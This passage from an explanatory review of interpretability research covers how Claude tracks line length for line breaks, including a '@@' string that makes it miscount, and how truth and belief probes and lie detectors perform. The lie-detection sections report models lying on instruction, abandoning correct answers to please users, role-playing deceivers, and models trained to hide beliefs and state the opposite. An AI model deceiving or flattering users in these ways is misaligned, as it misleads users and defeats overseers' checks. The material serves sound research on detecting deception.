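As the counts move apart, this falls from 1 to −0.44, climbs back to just above zero, and falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of ripple in Claude and called it "ringing". They showed that it arises whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to share a few dimensions. Claude's curve differs from the idealised one because it spaces successive counts more closely as they get higher, but waves of this kind still explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components.

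### From token lengths to a line break

Claude builds the count mostly with attention heads in its first two layers. At the start of a line, a counting head attends to the last line break. After a few tokens, it starts to spread its attention over recent tokens instead, at a point that differs from head to head. The attention left on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line has. The head converts this to characters at about four per token, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. If the line about aluminium had nine tokens, the first estimate would be 36, and long tokens such as "element" would raise it. Each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. Five of these heads account for 93% of the variance in the count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97%.

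Next, Claude compares the count with the line width. At each line break, it uses a second curve to store the length of the line that just ended. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads make the comparison. Each one multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and the line break's activation by another, then takes the dot product of the results. The matrices rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

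The idealised curve shows why this works. Rotating each of its three waves by the right amount turns *v(c)* into *v(c + 8)* for every *c* at once. The dot product with the vector for width *k* is then *g(φ)* with *φ = 2π(k − c − 8)/150*, which depends only on how many characters remain. For a width of 50:

| Count | Characters remaining | Dot product on a plain circle | Dot product with three waves |
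|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 18 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 38 | 0.31 | −0.44 |

The head responds most when eight characters remain, whatever the width, and the extra bends make the response sharper. If Claude stored the count and the width as single numbers, the dot product would only multiply them. A count of 42 with a width of 50 would give 2,100, and so would a count of 21 with a width of 100, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 79 in the second. A model could also solve this without the curve, by copying the width to the current token and subtracting the count.

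Claude's weights fit the rotation account well. In the raw activations, the cosine similarity between count vectors and width vectors is at most about 0.25. After the boundary head's matrices transform the vectors, the similarity is close to 1 for widths slightly above the count. The matrices of a randomly chosen head in the same layer produce almost no pattern.

A single boundary head produces similar output for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so that output alone cannot distinguish them. Claude uses about three heads with different offsets, and their combined output separates all the values in the relevant range.

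Late in the network, Claude combines the characters remaining with the length of the word it is about to predict. It holds the two quantities in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single linear function can compute the difference between them. With 8 characters remaining, the difference for "aluminum" is 8 − 9 = −1, so Claude should break the line. For "tin" it is 8 − 4 = 4, so the word fits. On real text, a flat boundary based on this geometry ranked a place that needed a line break above one that did not 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this step does not explain how Claude handles words of several tokens, or several likely words of different lengths.

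### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the curve, the researchers changed the count at the end of the line about aluminium. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count *c*,

*a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c*,

in three neighbouring early layers. They also adjusted the count at the previous token to match. Making the change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter whether Claude broke the line. Deleting the subspace made Claude's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. The same two tests gave similar results for the two-dimensional subspace that holds the characters remaining.

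This is the selective kind of failure that Harding's test for use requires. But as with the weekdays in Mistral, the substitutions do not show that the shape of the curve matters, because they would work equally well if later layers recognised 150 unrelated vectors. The boundary heads' weights give unusually direct evidence that the shape matters. The dot product in a boundary head operates on the relation between states, as Mallory requires. Researchers did not fit these matrices to the counts, whereas Hewitt and Manning fitted theirs to sentence trees.

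An intervention could test the shape more directly. If the heads respond to the difference between the two positions, moving both the count and the stored width forward by ten characters should leave Claude's decision almost unchanged, while moving only one of them should change it noticeably.

### A string that disturbs the count

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for text that would make Claude miscount. They examined what else the counting heads do and found that some respond to the string "@@", which is used as a marker in programmers' records of changes to a file. In such a record, the text to be counted may start at the marker instead of at the line break.

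The researchers then put "@@" into the prompt about aluminium, without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one now attended to "@@" as well, and Claude no longer predicted the break properly. They tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from its original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few lowered it much more, mainly strings that occur in code or as separators. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention away tended to lower the probability more.

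The "@@" string also misled Claude on direct questions about which of two pieces of text was shorter. Claude's answer depended on how much text came after the "@@", as it would if counting restarted there. This is better evidence of miscounting than the missing line break, which could have many causes.

Whether the internal state is wrong depends on what it represents, as with the cow at night. If it represents "characters since the last line break or @@", it is accurate even in the altered prompt. The simpler content, "characters since the last line break", is preferable because of how Claude uses the state in prose. Claude compares it with a line width, and the comparison works only if both measure whole lines. For that use, a count that starts at "@@" is wrong, and the error explains the misplaced break.

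The evidence still falls short of Harding's test for misrepresentation. Inserting "@@" disrupts heads that attend from one line break to another, so it may corrupt the stored width and leave the current count intact. A test would read both quantities from the activations after the insertion, correct whichever was wrong, and check whether the line break returned. The same procedure could explain Claude's ordinary mistakes. Probes for individual counts have a typical error of five characters after layer 1, and the choice between "aluminum" and a new line depends on a difference of one character.

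### How much depends on the chosen features and subspace

The researchers first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. They were training probes for quantities Claude does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the count and the width, and did not expect to find the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for by examining the features. Dictionaries of three sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the tiling is not an artifact of one dictionary. However, some features for the same range of counts also distinguish between wide and narrow lines, so the division is not completely fixed.

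The subspace depends on which counts one includes. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used text 150 characters wide and found a helix in several open models. One turn spanned 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B. Three different models are unlikely to share a natural period so close to the experimenters' line width. Principal components of any smoothly changing series tend to look like waves whose length reflects the length of the series, so the single turn is probably in part a product of the method. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) extended the range in Llama from 150 to 300 characters, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 69% to 18%. This problem does not affect the alignment in Claude's boundary heads, which comes from probes for single counts and the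 model's own weights.

Todd and colleagues also compared two three-dimensional subspaces of Llama's layer 5. The first contained the top three principal components of the average activations, and deleting it raised the typical error in placing a line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150. The second was spanned by probes for the count and for its position on the helix. Deleting it had little effect at widths up to 150, although the count could be read from it too.

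### Other models

The closest match to Claude's mechanism is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, by Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026). They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of a given number of words and found three heads in layer 18 that respond more strongly as the sentence nears its end. The target length and the current position lie on two curves, and the heads align these curves with different offsets. The similarities show the same ringing as in Claude.

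They then tested prompts containing several random strings of equal length, so the model had to infer the length. When they replaced the activations at the end of the earlier strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, Llama predicted that the next string would end at about the shorter length. So Llama uses the stored length. As with Claude, though, the swap does not test the shape of the curve. The same heads were also active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells.

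Not every count takes this form. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied three smaller models and reported one-dimensional curves for the depth of nested brackets and the column of a table, but no orderly curve for the size of numbers. Even the result for brackets is doubtful, because in the model they illustrate, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 is clearly separate. They measured their interventions' effect on probes, not on what the models wrote.

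Todd and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether the shape itself improves performance, using Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a small set of added weights to bring the model's states for each count closer to an ideal helix, without training on where to break lines. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Training the states towards evenly spaced points on a straight line instead reduced it to 8.4, so most of the gain did not require a helix. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error to just 12.9, which means the training had also changed something outside the helix.

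## Truth in language models: conditions for a represented belief

A researcher who probes a model for the number of characters in a line can check the probe by counting the characters. A probe for what a model takes to be true is much harder to check, because the researcher usually knows what is true but not what the model believes. If the probe labels statements correctly, it may be detecting the model's beliefs or something else that correlates with truth in the test data.

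The difference between what is true and what a model takes to be true matters for lie detection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if a prompt tells the model to deceive and the model wrongly answers a question it otherwise gets right. Many researchers hope to catch such replies by comparing them with what a probe reads from the model's activations. This works only if the model has an internal state for what it takes to be true and the probe reads that state. A lie detector should not flag a model that sincerely answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but a perfect falsehood detector would. Neither would necessarily flag statements that mislead without being false, and *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models reliably deceive in this way.

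### Early truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false statements, such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba", on six topics. They trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations on five topics, then tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. When they gave one of the models a few labelled examples and asked it directly whether statements were true, it was right about 54% of the time.

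Hardly any of their statements contained "not". Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are their results for the fourth layer from the end, where guessing would give about 50%:

| Test statements | Probes trained on plain statements | Probes also trained on negations from the other topic |
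|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.1% | |
| Negated scientific facts | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Facts about companies | 76.6% | |
| Negated facts about companies | 46.0% | 62.9% |

These probes scored 37%, which is worse than guessing, so they had learned to detect something that accompanies truth in plain statements and falsehood in negated ones. It could be how closely the words are associated, since "earth", "orbit" and "sun" are related whether or not the sentence contains "not".

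In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) had more success with Llama 2. They built one kind of probe by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and using the difference as a direction. In the two larger models, probes trained on statements of the forms "*x* is larger than *y*" and "*x* is smaller than *y*" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean.

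Part of the disagreement comes from researchers probing different layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind, but its AUROC on negated ones was about 0, meaning it scored the false statement above the true one in nearly every comparison. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same kind of statement also did well on negated ones.

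Layer depth cannot fully explain whether a probe transfers to negated statements, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed late layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that this transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe, and the model Levinstein and Herrmann used, LLaMA 30B, was an early one.

### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

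| Condition | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Compare the probe's output with settled facts |
| Coherence | The values for logically related sentences fit together | Compare a sentence with its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other sentences |
| Uniformity | One way of reading the state works for all subjects | Train the probe on some subjects and test it on others |
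| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Change the state and see whether the output changes as a change of belief would imply |

Accuracy is a stricter requirement than the information condition. A state that marked every truth as false and every falsehood as true would carry perfect information about truth, and a probe could learn to reverse it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to someone who makes good forecasts of share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, even though the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

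Identifying a model's beliefs also requires assuming that some of them are accurate. A researcher studying how a model represents years can compare its states with the actual years in the text, but nobody has a comparable list of a model's beliefs. The researcher therefore has to begin with questions on which the model's belief and the truth almost certainly agree. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that an interpreter facing an unknown language must likewise assume that its speakers are mostly right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining.

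The other reason is that we attribute beliefs to a model partly to explain why it performs well, and beliefs help it perform well because they are true. A state that represents grammatical number but is often wrong can still explain a model's grammatical mistakes. But if a model performs well while its supposed beliefs are mostly false, something else must explain its performance.

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy only on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. On questions the model gets wrong, high accuracy would count against a probe, because the probe would be tracking the facts instead of the model's beliefs.

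They regard a separate error condition as redundant, because a state that assigns truth values can always assign the wrong one. This is correct if the state represents truth. But if it represents what most people believe, it may be accurate even when it marks a popular misconception as "true", so they still need to specify what counts as an error.

### Coherence between a sentence and its negation

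The probabilities of a sentence *s* and its negation must add up to one:

*P(s) + P(not s) = 1*.

To be coherent, a probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. If it gives the second sentence 0.8, the two probabilities add up to 1.7, and no single degree of belief fits both. Coherence also applies to combinations of sentences. If the probe gives "Proust was a French author" 0.8, it must give "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" between 0.7 and 0.8, whichever half comes first.

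In 2022 Burns and colleagues turned this idea into a method for training probes without any labels, contrast-consistent search. For a sentence and its negation, with outputs *p⁺* and *p⁻*, the probe minimises

*(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²*.

The first term penalises incoherence, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, while 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01. According to Levinstein and Herrmann, Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model they tested that has the one-directional design of today's chatbots.

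A probe can satisfy this formula without distinguishing true sentences from false ones. If it gives 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with "not", the loss is below 0.001. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, they got almost exactly this solution. In the last layer, the outputs averaged 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55%.

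They argue that testing more of the laws of probability would not isolate truth either. For example, the probability that a sentence is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to one. The example does not establish this, because a probe for that property would give the negated sentence a different number, the probability that the *negation* is true and commonly believed. For well-known facts, the probe's outputs for a sentence and its negation would still add up to about one. For "There is an even number of stars in the Milky Way", the total would be close to zero, since hardly anyone believes either the sentence or its negation. Coherence tests on open questions can therefore expose some probes for properties other than truth that would pass tests on settled facts. They would not expose a probe that reads the beliefs of some other coherent person, such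 as the average author of the training text.

### What else a truth probe might track

The most obvious alternative to truth is likelihood, because true sentences are often more probable as text. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability Llama 2 70B gives it was 0.85 for plain statements about cities, but −0.63 for negated ones. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Negated statements therefore separate truth from likelihood. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements on some datasets where the two conflict.

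Their interventions separate truth from likelihood less well. They gave the 13-billion-parameter model statements about Spanish words and asked whether each was true or false. Then they pushed the activations for false statements along a truth direction and measured how far this closed the gap between the model's answers to false and true statements. The averaging method, applied to plain and negated statements about cities, produced a direction that closed 85% of the gap. A direction from an ordinary linear probe closed only 33%, although the two kinds of probe classified these statements about equally well. But a direction for likely text, also found by averaging, closed 70%. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among these Spanish statements, so it is hard to separate their effects in this experiment. The correlation is −0.89 for the negated versions, so repeating the intervention on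 them would be a much better test.

Common belief is harder to rule out as what the activations represent. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish what is true from what people generally accept. For that, researchers need popular misconceptions that the model reliably rejects when asked. Azaria and Mitchell's early dataset instead included at least one misconception, "Humans have five senses," as a scientific fact.

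A probe may also track what the user wants to hear. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked Llama-3.3-70B science questions, then asked them again with a biography added in which the user claims expertise and favours a particular answer. They counted the model as lying when it abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies.

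In another test, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to play a dishonest person. They labelled true statements as the lies, because the user then expects falsehoods. With these labels, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not cleanly track either.

When a model role-plays, its answers can also reflect the beliefs of a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same character's prompt. Because the character is the same for both kinds of answer, detecting that the model is playing a conspiracy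 theorist does not help to tell them apart.

Using only two labels may be part of the problem. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared probes across 16 models and found that those with two classes partly tracked proxies for truth, and that those with more classes did considerably better.

### Does one direction work for every subject?

Ying and colleagues also tested uniformity, using statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the other four. Such probes missed the lies told to please the user, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general truth directions and directions specific to one subject.

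The joint probe is weaker evidence of uniformity than it appears. The activations have 8,192 dimensions, so one linear probe can add together several unrelated directions, each of which works for one kind of statement. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be such a mixture. A stricter test is to check whether the probe can detect a kind of lie it was not trained on.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) ran a test of this sort on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs and state the opposite, confirming the beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Across 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters, lie detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt simply told the models to lie. But every detector that used activations did much worse on the 13 trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy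 of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in it.

The complexity of statements also limits uniformity. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. The direction also changed when the model was asked whether a statement was correct instead of just being shown the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein would not necessarily count such differences as failures. A single rule that predicted the direction for each kind of sentence would restore uniformity.

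### Which features change the answer

A successful truth probe may rely mostly on information that the model ignores. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. If a sparse autoencoder gives feature *i* the direction *d_i* and the strength *f_i*, the output of a probe with weights *w* for the activation *a* is approximately

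*w · a ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)*.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by the size of *w · d_i*, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. They also ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then deleted features and counted how often the answer flipped. Deleting 16 features that were on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. In a further test, they chose the features on one half of the statements and deleted them on the other half. This flipped 12.2% of answers for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for random ones, so the probe-only features were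 more relevant than the main result suggests. The shared features were also bound to do well, since they were chosen partly for how sensitive the output was to them.

It is doubtful that the shared features carry a belief. Deleting them changed 90 answers in a sample of 800, 86 of them from "True" to "False". If Gemma first judged each statement and then reversed its judgement to deceive, deleting evidence that a statement is true should have pushed the answer towards "True". The change fits better with features that favour saying "True", whatever the model believes. The evidence is not decisive, because Gemma often failed to follow the instruction to deceive, giving the correct answer 40% of the time.

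Ying and colleagues also found a difference between reading and steering. They moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B along truth directions and compared the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer to factual questions. Directions specific to one subject raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. Both effects are small, and neither supports the idea that the model uses one general record of what is true.

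### Inferring a belief from many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether a model acts as if it had a single degree of belief, using the model's outputs rather than its activations. The model had to judge whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way the result of a social science experiment will go. Each problem had 500 cases, and for each case Smolin and Wilder asked the model for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, ratings, decisions and bets.

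Their statistical model gives each case one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the degree of belief. For decisions with a stated threshold *τ*, one version assumes that

*logit Pr(act) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ)]*,

where *logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))*. Suppose a prompt tells the model that missing a case of kidney disease is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient. The threshold is then one third. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 3, a belief of 0.2 gives an 11% chance of recommending the test, and a belief of 0.6 gives a 96% chance.

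Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, which is good evidence that the answers of capable models are consistent with one another.

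This is evidence that the model's behaviour shows something like coherence and use, but it does not identify an internal state, because several separate mechanisms could produce answers that fit one number. The estimate also applies to one moment, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change considerably while it reasons.

Their method could still supply a measure of the model's belief that does not depend on the facts, which truth probes have lacked. Researchers could train a probe to predict *z* from the activations and test it on cases where the model is confidently wrong. In those cases, the probe's output should match *z* if it detects beliefs and the facts if it detects truth. They could then edit the activation so that the probe's output rises from 0.2 to 0.6. If the state is the model's belief that the patient is ill, the stated probability should rise to about 0.6,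 the chance of recommending the test in the example above should rise from 11% to 96%, and bets and ratings should change to match.
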